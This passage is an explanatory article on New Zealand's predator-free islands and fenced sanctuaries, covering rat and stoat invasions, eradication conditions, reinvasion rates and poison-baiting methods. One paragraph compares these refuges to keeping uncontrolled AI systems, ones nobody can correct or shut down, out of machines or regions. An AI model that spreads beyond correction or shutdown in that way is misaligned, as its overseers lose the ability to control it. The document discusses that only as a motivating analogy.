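# Predator-free islands and fenced sanctuaries in New Zealand as defended refuges

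## Why New Zealand keeps predator-free refuges

Predator-free refuges in New Zealand are places where people have removed the introduced mammals that eat native wildlife and now work to keep them out. Some are offshore islands, and others are areas of the main islands enclosed by fences that rats and stoats cannot normally climb, jump over or dig under. The refuges exist because the same mammals still live almost everywhere else in the country.

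In 2016 the government set the goal of ridding all of New Zealand of rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels by 2050. The Department of Conservation leads the programme, called Predator Free 2050. The department's *Predator Free 2050 National Action Plan 2026–2030* states that nobody yet knows an achievable and sustainable path to that goal, and that most of the country's threatened species survive only where people keep managing predators.

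### A fauna without land mammals

Before people arrived, New Zealand's only land mammals were small bats. Its flightless birds, frogs, reptiles and large insects evolved with predators that hunted by sight, and defended themselves by staying still and using camouflage, according to the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026). Staying still does little to protect them from mammals that hunt by scent. Many native species are also long-lived and slow to grow, so their populations recover slowly from losses.

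*The eradication of mammals from New Zealand islands* (Clout and Russell, 2006) summarises the two waves in which the mammals arrived. Polynesian settlers, who probably arrived less than 800 years ago, brought one species of rat and the domestic dog. Hunting by people and predation by these mammals then wiped out at least 40 vertebrate species, mainly birds. Europeans began to settle about 200 years ago and introduced another 52 mammal species, of which 30 became established. At least 12 more vertebrate species went extinct. The country has lost over 40% of the land birds it had before people came, and the department classes more than three quarters of the surviving native reptiles, birds, bats and freshwater fish as threatened or at risk.

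The mammals that matter most to anyone running a refuge are these:

- The kiore, or Pacific rat, came with the Polynesian settlers and swims poorly.
- The Norway rat arrived around 1790 and can swim a kilometre of open water.
- The ship rat, also called the black rat, arrived around 1860 and climbs well, which puts nests in trees within its reach.
- The house mouse arrived in 1824, eats insects and lizards, and fits through gaps that stop everything else.
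- The mustelids (the stoat, the weasel and the ferret) arrived in the 1880s, and since almost any female stoat is pregnant, one animal can found a population.
- The brushtail possum, an Australian marsupial that settlers released for its fur, eats leaves and fruit and also robs nests.
- Feral cats kill birds, bats and lizards, and the government added them to its national target list only in March 2026.
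- The hedgehog eats lizards and insects, including the large flightless wētā.

### Big South Cape Island

Until the 1960s, many scientists blamed forest clearance for the decline of native birds and thought of the introduced mammals as part of the natural system. Events on Big South Cape Island did much to change that view. Bell, Bell and Merton (2016), two of whom took part in the rescue there, give the fullest account in *The legacy of Big South Cape*.

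Big South Cape Island, or Taukihepa, covers 1,040 ha and lies 1.5 km off Stewart Island in the far south. Māori families go there each April and May to harvest the chicks of the sooty shearwater, a burrowing seabird also called the muttonbird. The island had no rats and still had birds that had vanished from the mainland.

In January 1955 Thane Riney, a member of a museum expedition, trapped a single ship rat near the beach. *Rodent incursions on New Zealand islands*, by Russell and Clout, records that she had active corpora lutea, tissue that forms in the ovary after ovulation and persists through pregnancy, so she may have been carrying young. Officers of the New Zealand Wildlife Service visited in 1956 and 1961 and found no rats. The fishing boats that brought the families over moored with ropes to the shore, and the families had seen rats aboard. On the second visit Brian Bell discussed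 this with them and outlined some basic precautions. That advice and 1.5 km of sea seem to have been the island's only defences.

In May 1963 one of the muttonbirders found gnawed potatoes in his hut, but he only told Bell later. When the families arrived early in 1964, rats had eaten the stores and stripped the wallpaper as high as they could reach to get at the paste. The rats had no rival rodents and few predators on the island, and their population exploded, which ecologists call an irruption. By April most of the birds had gone from the northern half of the island. By August the robins and fernbirds had disappeared altogether, and searchers found no seeds or seedlings in the forest.

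Sir Robert Falla, who chaired the Nature Conservation Council, expected the birds and the rats to reach a balance and preferred to monitor them. The Wildlife Service chose a salvage operation instead. Its team landed in the southern winter, two weeks late because of gales. They caught 36 South Island saddlebacks and moved them to two small rat-free islands, which saved the bird. They also caught nine bush wrens, but three died in captivity and the six they released on a neighbouring island left no lasting population. The last sighting was in 1972. Both snipe they held died before the transfer. Nobody tried to move the greater short-tailed bats, because zoologists had not yet recognised them as a separate species. The conservation society Forest & Bird (1996) reported that two native birds, a bat and a flightless weevil went extinct as a result of the invasion.

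Falla later suggested that the rat of 1955 belonged to a population that went unnoticed for eight years. Bell and colleagues reject this because the officer who came in 1956 trapped kiore on a nearby island and would have reported rats on this one. Two short visits are weak evidence that an animal is absent. The speed of the later collapse is stronger evidence, since rats that emptied half an island within a year of the first gnawed potatoes could hardly have lived there unseen since 1955. Genetic evidence also counts against Falla's suggestion. Robins and colleagues (2016), in *Where did the rats of Big South Cape Island come from?*, compared DNA from the island's rats with DNA from rats in the surrounding region and ruled out Stewart Island as the source, whether by swimming or by boat. The rats probably came from some distance away, carried by a vessel.

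The first known arrival of rats had no lasting effect, but the next destroyed most of what made the island worth protecting. No one in 1955 could have observed any difference between the two. The rats stayed until 2006, when an aerial poisoning operation removed them. Part of the money came from the settlement of a Californian oil spill that had killed thousands of shearwaters. Saddlebacks returned in 2011, but the wren, the snipe and the bat could not be brought back because none could be found anywhere.

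### What eradication requires

The arrival of a rat on Big South Cape in 1955 was an incursion, in which one or a few pests arrive but do not establish a population. The arrival of rats in 1963 was an invasion. When a species returns and breeds after people have eradicated it, the event is a reinvasion.

New Zealand's conservation managers took their strict definition of eradication from two Australian government scientists. *Eradication of Australia's vertebrate pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) defines it as the complete and permanent removal of a species' wild populations from a defined area, by a campaign with an end date. A campaign without an end date is control, which means killing a share of the population year after year. Government documents often call control "suppression", and they use "elimination" for an intermediate state in which the resident animals are gone and newcomers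 still arrive but do not breed.

Bomford and O'Brien first published their conditions for eradication in 1995. The first three are necessary:

1. People remove the animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density.
2. Immigration is zero.
3. Every animal that can breed is at risk from the methods in use.

The other three decide whether eradication is a better choice than control:

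4. Searchers can detect the animals when very few are left.
5. A comparison of costs and benefits, with future benefits discounted, favours eradication.
6. The social and political setting allows it.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks, because survivors of a cull have more food and breed faster, while each one takes more effort to find. On Raoul Island, north of New Zealand, finding and removing the last feral goat took 1,000 days of hunting. The third condition fails if even a few animals avoid traps or refuse bait, so the team that cleared possums from Kapiti Island used traps, poison and dogs. Whether the fifth is met depends heavily on how one values the future. In a hypothetical case that Bomford and O'Brien work through, eradication can pay for itself over 30 years if a benefit in year 30 counts as much as one today, but not at a discount rate of 10% a year.

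The second condition matters most for a refuge. Bomford and O'Brien accept that a physical barrier, or a belt of continuous control around the edge, can in principle bring immigration to zero. But they consider both expensive and always liable to fail, and they add that having to keep spending at the edge removes the main attraction of eradication, which is that the spending stops. As a warning, they cite California, where the state counted 27 successful eradication programmes against insects, 15 of them against the same fruit fly.

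### Three kinds of protected place

New Zealand protects wildlife from mammals on offshore islands cleared of them, in fenced mainland sanctuaries, and in unfenced areas under continuous control. The practical difference between these refuges is how hard it is for another mammal to get in.

Water is the barrier that protects island refuges. The Department of Conservation's *Ecological restoration of offshore islands* reports that more than 100 offshore islands have been cleared of all introduced pest mammals. Russell and Broome (2016), in *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand*, put the number at 117. These were roughly a third of all the islands larger than 5 ha but only about 10% of the total offshore area, because managers had mostly cleared small, uninhabited islands. In 1963 the predator-free share of the area was 0.5%. Campbell Island, the largest island cleared, covers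 about 11,300 ha and lies far to the south, well beyond the distance a rat can swim. The next big project is Auckland Island, at 46,000 ha, which the Department of Conservation expects to more than double the area of pest-free islands.

Fenced sanctuaries were meant to solve three problems with unfenced ones. In the 1990s, conservation managers set up "mainland islands", forest reserves where they trapped and poisoned pests intensively. Innes (2024) describes the problems with these reserves in *How pest-fenced ecosanctuaries and Predator Free 2050 can work together better*. Pests always walked back in, so the most vulnerable birds could not return. Killing possums often led to more ship rats. The sites also depended on poison decade after decade.

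A ring fence encloses a site completely. A peninsula fence runs from coast to coast across a neck of land, and animals can swim or walk around its ends. *New Zealand ecosanctuaries*, a survey by Innes, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2019), reports seven sanctuaries of each type among projects larger than 25 ha that control several pest species with substantial community involvement. The only fenced sanctuary added since then is the 94 ha Point Bush sanctuary in Canterbury, where the fence was completed in 2021 but pest removal was still unfinished in 2024.

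Two ring-fenced sanctuaries serve as reference points. Zealandia, in a valley in the city of Wellington, was the first. Its staff began testing fence designs in 1994 and completed an 8.6 km fence around 225 ha in 1999, according to Predator Free NZ's *Fenced sanctuaries*. Maungatautari, a forested mountain in the Waikato region, is the largest, with 47 km of fence around about 3,400 ha. It has fifteen times Zealandia's area but only five and a half times as much fence. It is twice the size of the other ring-fenced sanctuaries combined, and the national total is only about 5,000 ha. The term "predator-free" needs some care even at Maungatautari, because mice have been abundant there since 2011, when its managers decided they could no longer afford to find and remove them all.

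Unfenced control covers far more land than the pest-free islands. The 2019 survey counted 51 unfenced mainland sanctuaries, and the Department of Conservation supports 20 large landscape projects covering more than 1 million ha in total. In June 2025, over 2.5 million ha of New Zealand were under sustained control of some kind, more than fifty times the area of the islands.

New Zealand still needs refuges despite its large-scale predator control because some native birds cannot survive alongside even a few predators. Kiwi and tūī, a common honeyeater, can survive where a few remain, but the saddleback, the hihi and the kākāpō, a large flightless parrot, depend on islands and sanctuaries where people have removed several predator species completely. Land with even a few rats cannot replace these refuges, however large the area.

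Unfenced projects may now be able to do some of what previously required a fence. In South Westland, on the west coast of the South Island, a project has tried to remove possums, rats and stoats from a large unfenced forest, and initial assessments suggest it has kept at least 20,000 ha clear. Independent verification was still under way at the time of the department's 2025 review. The result still depends on a buffer zone where staff keep hunting the animals that come in from outside.

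### Holding a place that leaks

Water and fences reduce immigration but rarely stop it completely. A rat can cross any width of sea on a boat, and a fallen tree can open a fence overnight. A defended refuge therefore fails Bomford and O'Brien's second condition more or less permanently, so its managers must instead find and kill each newcomer before it breeds. The other conditions apply again to every intruder. A single rat in 3,400 ha of forest is about as low a density as searchers will ever face, and if that rat avoids traps, the third condition fails too.

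Defending a refuge has no end date. It includes quarantine, which means checking people, boats, vehicles and goods before they enter, and surveillance, which means continuously searching inside the refuge for signs of intruders. The new fences were advertised around 2000 as an end to trapping and poisoning, a claim Innes judges only partly true. Fences made it possible to eradicate predators inside them, but staff still trap and poison, mostly to remove animals that arrived within the past month.

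These refuges also interest people who worry about uncontrolled AI, meaning AI systems that nobody can correct or shut down. If such systems spread and nobody could remove them from the world's computers, people might still try to keep them out of a set of machines, a facility or a region. New Zealand's conservation managers have spent decades defending islands and fenced sanctuaries against predators that remain outside, and they have recorded many of their failures.

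## Choosing a site and estimating how often predators will return

A refuge is harder to defend the more often predators get in, and that depends largely on the site. To compare sites, a planner needs to know how far each nearby predator species can travel and how many arrivals similar places have had per year. New Zealand has good evidence on travel distances and long lists of arrivals, but planners can calculate a yearly rate from only a few of those lists.

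### How far rats and stoats swim

Norway rats are the best swimmers among the rodents. Russell and Clout inferred from where the species lives and which islands it has returned to that it crosses up to 1 km of water comfortably and, more rarely, up to 2 km when mudflats, rocks or tides help. They found two cases of ship rats crossing about 500 m of calm water, presumably by swimming. Kiore seldom reach new islands on their own, and every mouse on record came ashore with stores or equipment.

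Most rats could not swim nearly that far. *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) describes a trial in Tonga in which only one of nine ship rats released 5 m from shore reached it. The review also argues that Norway rats can routinely swim 1 km, by multiplying a speed of 1.4 km/h by 45 minutes. That calculation is weak because laboratory rats kept up that speed for only a few seconds, and most lasted less than half an hour in water near 20°C. The islands that Norway rats have reached are better evidence. The trials and the island records are consistent if a few unusual rats make the long swims, which is plausible because the rats in the trials differed greatly and improved with practice. If there is a large rat population on the opposite shore, planners have to allow for its best swimmers.

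The older estimate of how far stoats could swim was at least 1.2 km, and managers usually treated islands more than 1.5 km offshore as safe. Earlier reviewers based the limit on the most distant island they thought stoats had reached by swimming. They excluded islands further out that had stoats because they assumed people had taken them there.

Veale, Hannaford and colleagues (2011), in *Modelling the distribution of stoats on New Zealand offshore islands*, tested which features of an island predict the presence of stoats. Distance and area did, but human settlement and landing structures did not, which suggests that stoats swim to islands rather than arrive by boat. In the model, a 50 ha island has at least an even chance of having had stoats if it lies within 1,750 m of a source population, and for a 500 ha island the distance is about 2,600 m. These chances cover the whole period since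 stoats were introduced, not a single year. The model also gave a 92% chance for Rotoroa, an island near Auckland with no stoat records, and people have since found possible stoat footprints there.

Two arrivals extended the range further. In 2010, managers trapped a male stoat on Rangitoto, 3 km off Auckland, a year after removing the island's introduced mammals. In *Genetic population assignment reveals a long-distance incursion to an island*, Veale, Clout and Gleeson used its DNA to show that it had come from the mainland after the eradication rather than survived it. It may have stopped at a smaller island on the way, but the longer leg of that route is still 2.6 km. At about the same time, a female reached Kapiti, 5 km offshore, and bred. *Unwelcome visitors*, a forensic study of the Kapiti stoats, concludes that she probably drifted and swam from the mainland.

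In *Swimming capabilities of stoats and the threat to inshore sanctuaries*, King, Veale and colleagues tested nine captive stoats against a current in a tank. Four swam strongly for more than an hour, and one female covered 1.8 km in nearly two hours. The animals had lived in cages for at least a year, so fit wild stoats might do better. Nobody saw the Kapiti stoat cross, and a floating log may have carried it part of the way. A fishing party near Kapiti once saw a possum travelling this way. King and colleagues advise managers to treat every island within 3 to 5 km of the shore as at risk.

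In Fiordland, in the far south-west, stoats also use islands as stepping stones. Chalky Island is 2.5 km from the mainland, but three islands in between divide the crossing into shorter swims, so in 1999 managers removed stoats from the whole chain. Elliott and colleagues (2010) modelled stoat arrivals on the region's small islands. According to Veale and colleagues' summary, arrivals fell sharply beyond 500 m, to about one stoat per island every ten years. Even arrivals this rare can start a new population, because a single pregnant female is enough.

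### Why lists of arrivals are not rates

Russell and Clout collected records of 42 rodent incursions on 27 islands from publications, office files and personal accounts. Sixteen involved Norway rats, fourteen involved mice, three involved ship rats, and nine involved rats of unidentified species.

The list shows which rodents reach islands and by what routes, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires the number of island-years, which is the number of islands watched multiplied by the years they were watched. Ten arrivals in 20 island-years would mean one arrival per island every two years, while ten in 2,000 would mean one every two centuries. Russell and Clout give no island-years, and reconstructing them would be difficult because staff checked some islands every month and went years between visits to others.

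The count of arrivals is incomplete too. Rats reach Moturoa, 375 m offshore in the far north, every year, but the list has only one entry for the island. People notice rats near huts and jetties because that is where people spend time. Parasites provide evidence that rodents landed on nine islands, and some of these landings may have gone unnoticed at the time. But the list also includes a mouse that someone killed on a boat before it reached land.

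Counts of reinvasions have similar problems. Clout and Russell counted at least 19 reinvasions by Norway rats and four by ship rats up to 2004. But in four of the 19, Norway rats arrived on islands from which people had removed ship rats, and one of these four, on Moturoa, appears twice in the table. Without those four entries, the Norway rat total is 15.

Russell and colleagues updated the list in 2008, to 20 reinvasions by Norway rats on 12 islands and nine by ship rats on eight. Much of the increase came from older events. Two of the additional Norway rat cases dated from 1991 and 1994, and three of the ship rat cases from about 2000 or 2001. Any trend drawn from the two totals would therefore partly reflect how long news of a reinvasion takes to reach the people who keep the list.

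In the 2008 review, Norway rats also took an average of 4.5 years to return, and ship rats took just over seven. These averages are too pessimistic as a forecast for a newly cleared island because they leave out every island to which rats have not returned. By 2004 people had eradicated Norway rats from 44 islands, and most had no recorded reinvasion.

### The Noises Islands and Rakino

Half of the 20 Norway rat reinvasions in the 2008 list happened on two small islands in the Noises group, in the Hauraki Gulf near Auckland. Managers cleared Motuhoropapa (9 ha) in 1978. Rats were back by 1981 and returned five more times by 2002. They also returned four times to neighbouring Otata (22 ha).

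When Norway rats returned to the Noises after eradications, scientists at first concluded that the eradications had failed and that the rats were descendants of survivors. They had ruled out boats, and the nearest likely source, Rakino, was more than 2 km away. They believed that Norway rats swam no more than about 300 m, or 600 m in warmer water. That belief was based only on maps of where rats lived, and the returns to the Noises were evidence against it. Later researchers decided that rats were most probably swimming from Rakino.

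Managers needed three attempts to clear Rakino (148 ha). The first, in 1992, failed, and they stopped the second, in 1997, before it was complete. The third began in 2002 and succeeded. Managers also cleared Motuhoropapa and Otata again that year.

Before the final clearance, Motuhoropapa had been free of rats for 18 to 22 years in total, depending on which of two published dates for the third return is right. Rats had founded a new population there about once every three or four rat-free years, and on Otata about once every five or six. At those rates, one would expect two or three returns to the pair of islands in the five years after 2002. Russell and colleagues list none, although a rat that researchers had released on Motuhoropapa did swim to Otata. Five years without a return could be luck, especially as rats had sometimes returned to both islands in the same year. Still, the simplest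 explanation is that the rats had been coming from Rakino and that removing them there stopped the returns.

At Goat Island, north of Auckland, managers did not remove the source population. Only 50 m of water separates the island from the mainland at low tide. The Department of Conservation eradicated the island's ship rats in 1994, but they were back by 1996. Russell, Mackay and Abdelkrim eradicated them again in 2005 and detected new ones in May 2007 (*Insular pest control within a metapopulation context*, 2009).

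Even this narrow channel restricted the movement of rats. The rats caught on the island in 2005 had much less genetic variety than those on the mainland, which suggests that only a few animals had founded the population. By contrast, rats from two mainland sites 400 m apart had mixed thoroughly. When people clear rats from an unfenced area of the mainland, others usually move in within six months, but on Goat Island this took up to two years.

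The researchers recommend controlling rats on the nearby mainland as well as on the island. The controlled strip may have to be wide. Scimex's *Ship rats can roam for more than a kilometre* describes a study that followed radio-tagged ship rats at the edge of a Fiordland forest where poison had been dropped from the air. Of the ten survivors whose movements it reports, four moved between 657 m and 1,516 m into the treated area.

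### Ring fences and peninsula fences

Ring fences have a better record than many inshore islands. In *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand's biodiversity*, Innes, Lee and colleagues (2012) reported that they knew of no ring-fenced sanctuary that possums, ferrets, Norway rats, hedgehogs or rabbits had reinvaded, except where people had deliberately let animals in. Stoats and weasels had returned very rarely, and ship rats more often but still infrequently. However, managers often failed to remove mice or keep them out.

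This record also lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Innes and colleagues were replying to critics of fences and relied on the cases they knew about. Apart from Zealandia, every fenced sanctuary larger than 60 ha dated from 2004 or later, so most of the fences were still new.

A period without arrivals limits how high the arrival rate is likely to be. If people watch for *n* years and see nothing, a true rate above about 3/*n* a year is unlikely, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Suppose seven ring fences had each stood for six years without a Norway rat reinvasion. Those 42 fence-years would make a rate higher than one reinvasion per fence every 14 years unlikely, but they could not show the rate was zero. The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every reinvasion.

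Staff still trap and poison animals inside fences, which also helps keep the number of reinvasions low. The low number therefore does not mean that animals rarely get through.

Peninsula fences let in more. Tawharanui, a regional park north of Auckland, has a 2.7 km fence that cuts off 550 ha of a peninsula. In 2004 managers tried to eradicate ten mammal species there and succeeded with seven, while mice, rabbits and hedgehogs remained. Within about five years, all of the seven except ferrets had got back in. Staff recorded the following between 2005 and 2010:

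| Animal | Incidents | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ship rat | at least 6 | at least 47 |
| Norway rat | 6 | 10 |
| Rat, species not identified | 4 | 7 |
| Weasel | 4 | 4 |
| Stoat | 2 | 2 |
| Brushtail possum | at least 3 | 9 |
| Cat | more than 50 | at least 4 |

Excluding the cats, some of which must have entered repeatedly, there were at least 25 incidents, or about five a year. Ship rats bred inside the sanctuary in 2007–08, so the number of individual animals is a poor estimate of how many arrived.

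Predators most likely get in around the ends of the fence, where low tide exposes up to 60 m of beach. The managers chose not to extend the fence into the tidal zone because storms and shifting sand would have made it hard to build and costly to maintain, and it would have blocked public access along the coast. The park has 160,000 visitors a year, and predators can also arrive with vehicles and boats or through gaps in the fence. The managers could not prove which route any particular animal had used.

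### From a record to a forecast

A few other islands have usable records of predators arriving. Pregnant stoats have invaded Maud Island, 900 m offshore in the Marlborough Sounds, three times since 1982, according to Veale and colleagues. On Motuoruhi, off the Coromandel Peninsula, trappers caught eight stoats in 2003 and five new arrivals over the next eight years. Norway rats reach Ulva Island, 800 m from Stewart Island, every year, but Russell and colleagues report that a permanent grid of traps and bait stations has stopped them from establishing a population.

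| Site and species | Barrier | Record | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawharanui, all recorded species except cats | Peninsula fence | At least 25 incidents in about 5 years | 5 a year |
| Ulva, Norway rats | 800 m of water | Arrivals every year | At least 1 a year |
| Motuoruhi, stoats | Sea | 5 arrivals in 8 years | 1 every 1–2 years |
| Goat Island, ship rats | 50 m of water | 2 reinvasions, each within about 2 years | 1 every 2 years |
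| Motuhoropapa, Norway rats | Over 2 km of water | 6 reinvasions in 18–22 rat-free years | 1 every 3–4 years |
| Otata, Norway rats | Over 2 km of water | 4 reinvasions in about 22 rat-free years | 1 every 5–6 years |
| Maud Island, pregnant stoats | 900 m of water | 3 invasions in about 30 years | 1 every 10 years |
| Small Fiordland islands, stoats | More than 500 m of water | Model of arrivals | 1 every 10 years |

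The figures for Goat Island, Motuhoropapa and Otata are counts of new populations, so single rats may have arrived more often than the table shows. Distance alone does not explain the order of the sites. Rats reinvaded the two Noises islands, which are more than 2 km from Rakino, more times than stoats invaded Maud, although the stoats had less than half as far to travel. A planner should therefore compare a proposed site with one that has the same predator species nearby as well as a similar barrier.

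An arrival rate gives a rough forecast of whether predators will return. If arrivals are independent and average λ a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). An island that receives an average of one stoat a decade has a 63% chance of at least one arrival in ten years and a 95% chance in thirty, so the managers of a refuge meant to last indefinitely should expect a stoat to arrive eventually.

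In practice, predators arrive in bunches. When rat numbers surged on Stewart Island in 2001, people saw many rats swimming to boats moored 100 to 200 m offshore. A defence that copes with an average year may fail in a year like that.

Eradication may also change the reinvasion rate. Resident rats sometimes keep other rats out, and an island that already has one rodent species may be harder for another to colonise. Once the residents are gone, a newcomer has a better chance of surviving and breeding. Geneticists can estimate how many animals used to move between an island and the mainland, but these estimates may therefore be too low for the years after an eradication.

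The coordinator of Tawharanui has proposed a formula for what he calls a site's incursion probability:

IP = *d* + *a* − *q* + *p* + *e*

- *d* is the distance from the nearest or most probable source population.
- *a* is assistance, such as sea currents, freight and transport.
- *q* is quarantine, at the source or at the refuge.
- *p* covers the characteristics of the pest species, such as how well it swims or climbs and how it breeds.
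- *e* covers environmental factors, such as season, food and population pressure.

On this scale, an unfenced mainland reserve has an IP of 1 and a remote, well-managed island has an IP near 0, though no site has an IP of exactly 0.

Nobody can calculate a probability from this formula. Its terms have no units, and the coordinator acknowledges that their relative weights are unknown. The sum is not limited to values between 0 and 1, and the formula does not specify a period, although an incursion is much more likely in a decade than in a week. If *d* were simply distance, the plus sign in front of it would make distant sites riskier, so *d* must stand for a score that falls as distance increases. Addition is also the wrong operation for some of these factors. If a species cannot cross the water, a larger population on the far shore should not affect the risk, but adding the terms increases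 it.

The formula works better as a checklist. A planner can go through its five terms for each species and route, then use the record of a comparable site as a first guess at the rate. The formula treats distance and species as constants, and managers have little influence over the environment, so they can mainly change transport and quarantine. But distance was not constant for Rakino, where managers removed the nearest source population and so increased the distance that the next rat would have to swim.

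### Boundary length and area

Fenced sites also differ in how much fence they need for each hectare they protect:

| Sanctuary | Area | Fence | Fence per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealandia | 225 ha | 8.6 km | 38 m |
| Maungatautari | 3,400 ha | 47 km | 14 m |
| Tawharanui | 550 ha | 2.7 km | 5 m, with open ends |

Quadrupling a site's area only doubles its boundary if the shape stays the same, so large sanctuaries need less fence per hectare. The length of fence also depends on the site's shape. A circular site the size of Maungatautari, about 3,400 ha, would need about 21 km of fence, less than half of what Maungatautari has. Innes and colleagues found that 79% of fenced sanctuaries covered less than 240 ha, so most enclose little land per kilometre of fence.

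Fence length per hectare roughly indicates how much building and patrolling a site needs for the land it protects, but not how often predators get in. If every kilometre of fence is breached equally often, Maungatautari will have far more breaches than Zealandia, and an animal that gets through will have far more land to hide in. Tawharanui has by far the least fence per hectare, but that figure leaves out the beaches at either end of its fence.

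### Why the most isolated site is not always the best

Predators are least likely to return to remote islands. Innes and colleagues, who defend the use of fences, agree that islands are less likely to be reinvaded than fenced sanctuaries and cheaper to maintain. But few suitable islands are left. A suitable island must be a nature reserve, large enough to be worth the effort, far enough from the mainland, and not already cleared of predators. According to Russell and colleagues, the 128 islands within 2 km of New Zealand's three main islands make up more than half of its total offshore island area. Ruling out inshore sites would exclude most of the remaining opportunity.

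Many of New Zealand's land environments are also scarce or absent on islands. One national classification divides the country into 100 land environments, and 75 of them do not cover more than 100 ha on any island. Protecting the plants and animals of those environments where they naturally live requires a mainland refuge.

Another benefit of mainland refuges is that birds can spread from them into the surrounding country. Within 10 km of Maungatautari, the number of tūī in private gardens more than doubled after managers removed predators from the sanctuary. People can also visit mainland refuges easily and volunteer there, although every visit could let in a mouse or rat.

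Auckland's council accepted that trade-off when it decided to fence 500 ha of a second peninsula, at Shakespear Regional Park, which has 30,000 households nearby and 550,000 visitors a year. Its staff expected the new site to be harder to defend than Tawharanui. They went ahead because they had removed the intruders they detected at Tawharanui while native species there continued to recover.

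## Removing every predator from inside the boundary

Once a site is ready, and fenced if it is on the mainland, its managers have to kill every predator inside. They nearly always use a poison called brodifacoum against rodents, and helicopters spread it over all but the smallest islands. Managers use traps, dogs and hunters to remove larger animals and any that survive the poison.

### Why killing 99% fails

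Suppose an island has 10,000 rats and a poison drop kills 99% of them. The 100 survivors have the whole island's food to themselves. If their number doubles every three months, the population will be back to 10,000 in about 20 months. A 99.9% kill leaves ten rats and delays the recovery by only another ten months. Growth slows as food runs short, so a real population would take somewhat longer. Even two animals can be enough to repopulate an island. Researchers released one male and one female mouse on Saddle Island, which covers 6 ha, and within five months mice had filled it.

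If each of the 10,000 rats had the same independent chance *p* of surviving, the chance that none survived would be about e^(−10,000*p*). For a 95% chance of complete success, *p* would have to be about 1 in 200,000. No poison is that reliable if survival is a matter of luck for each animal. But rats tend to survive for shared reasons, such as living where no bait fell or having learned to avoid it. Planners therefore spend most of their effort closing gaps in coverage and making sure every animal will eat the bait.

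Some plans remove predators in stages. Predator Free NZ's *Kākāpō comeback* describes one for Stewart Island (Rakiura), in which poison would kill 99% of the predators, teams would then find and kill the rest, and staff would keep dealing with new arrivals. Without the second stage, the poisoning would be an expensive way to control predators rather than eradicate them.

### Testing the plan and choosing the poison

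An eradication begins with a feasibility study to determine whether the available methods can reach every target animal and what else they would kill. For Auckland Island, the study took three years and cost NZ$3 million, according to the Department of Conservation's *Preventing Extinctions & Saving Ecosystems*. The team temporarily cleared pigs from part of the island and spread harmless bait containing a tracer that marks the animals that eat it.

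Managers also test methods on smaller islands first. They wanted to know whether poisoning the rats on remote Raoul Island would kill its cats too, so they first tried it on Tuhua, a similar but more accessible island. Towns and Broome (2003) report in *From small Maria to massive Campbell* that the team there fitted six cats with transmitters. Two transmitters failed before the poison drop, and the other four cats died within ten days of it.

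Early rat poisons often acted too quickly. A rat that ate a little, fell ill and recovered would then avoid the bait. On Rurima Island in 1983, a team gave up on the fast-acting poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) after kiore developed an aversion to it. Brodifacoum, which stops blood from clotting, belongs to a group of anticoagulants that chemists developed in the late 1970s. A rodent can eat a lethal dose in one meal and feel nothing for several days, so it does not connect the illness with the bait. Russell and Broome regard this delay as the breakthrough that made deliberate eradication possible.

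The dose still matters, especially for mice. A typical 2 g pellet contains about 0.04 mg of brodifacoum. The published dose that kills half of mice is 0.52 mg per kilogram of body weight, so a quarter of a pellet would give a 20 g mouse that dose. But in one trial, a mouse from Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, survived ten times as much. Bait therefore has to stay edible long enough for the most resistant animals to eat several pellets.

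### Getting bait to every animal

The first planned eradications used bait stations, containers that people refill on foot. On Breaksea Island in Fiordland, workers cut a network of tracks, placed 743 stations about 50 m apart over 170 ha, and completed the baiting in 21 days in 1988. This method works on small islands but takes too many people on large or steep ones.

Helicopters solved the labour problem, but at first they spread bait unevenly. On Stanley Island in 1991, the pilot dropped pellets from a modified firefighting bucket, and most landed along the flight path, so workers had to fill possible gaps by hand. Later teams used mechanical spreaders that threw bait more evenly, and satellite positioning to keep pilots on straight, parallel lines. The satellite equipment malfunctioned in its first island trial, on Cuvier Island in 1993, but by 1996 it worked well enough for teams to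 clear Kapiti. It also records where the helicopter flew, so staff can map missed strips and bait them.

A flight map doesn't show whether bait was leaving the bucket, so the recorded line looks complete even if pellets block the opening for a few seconds. Blockages are more likely at low flow rates, so New Zealand's guidelines for mice set a minimum of 4 kg/ha from the bucket, although possum control with the same equipment uses about 1 kg/ha. Each flight line overlaps half the strip before it, which doubles the amount on the ground to 8 kg/ha, or about one pellet for every 2.5 m².

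Pilots then bait the whole island a second time. Young rodents that were still in the nest during the first drop may come out after that bait has spoiled. The second drop also makes up for mistakes in the first, especially if the pilot flies at right angles to the original lines, as on Tuhua. The drops were 10 days apart there and 25 days apart on Kapiti. For mice, the guidelines require a gap of at least 14 days.

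Teams usually drop bait in winter or early spring, when natural food is scarce and few rodents are breeding. The weather often makes this difficult. On Whenua Hou, off Stewart Island, staff camped beside the bait to keep it dry while they waited for a fine day to fly.

### The order of species and the last survivors

Where several species live together, the order of removal can determine whether the plan works. On Auckland Island, the department intends to remove pigs first, then mice, then cats. Pigs would interfere with the baiting for mice. Some cats would die from eating poisoned mice, and the rest would be hungrier and more likely to take bait.

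The pig plan uses temporary fences to divide the island into three blocks. Teams would start with corn-baited traps, which can catch whole family groups before the pigs learn to fear people. Shooters in helicopters with thermal cameras would follow, and then hunters with dogs would sweep each block. Finally, they would release "Judas pigs" fitted with satellite transmitters, which may lead hunters to any remaining pigs as they look for company.

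To kill the cats, the team would drop poisoned sausages about eight weeks after the first mouse baiting. Hunters, trappers and dog handlers would then use around 2,000 trail cameras to find any that remained. According to the Department of Conservation's *The scales of Maukahuka* (2026), staff were working on the island in 2026 with cameras that can send back data several times a day. This helps because a cat can be far from a camera by the time someone collects the pictures by hand.

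Some rodents survive a bait drop even though they have eaten the bait. Managers dropped bait twice on Maud Island in 2014 to remove mice, and about 60 days after the first drop they caught a live female old enough to have lived through both. Three of four mice trapped after the baiting and tested contained brodifacoum at levels well above the usual lethal dose, so they were either slow to die or unusually tolerant of the poison. The eradication succeeded, although mice invaded the island again in 2018. Managers generally wait two years before checking the result of a rodent eradication, because a few survivors are much harder to find than the larger population they would produce in that time.

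### From Maria Island to Campbell Island

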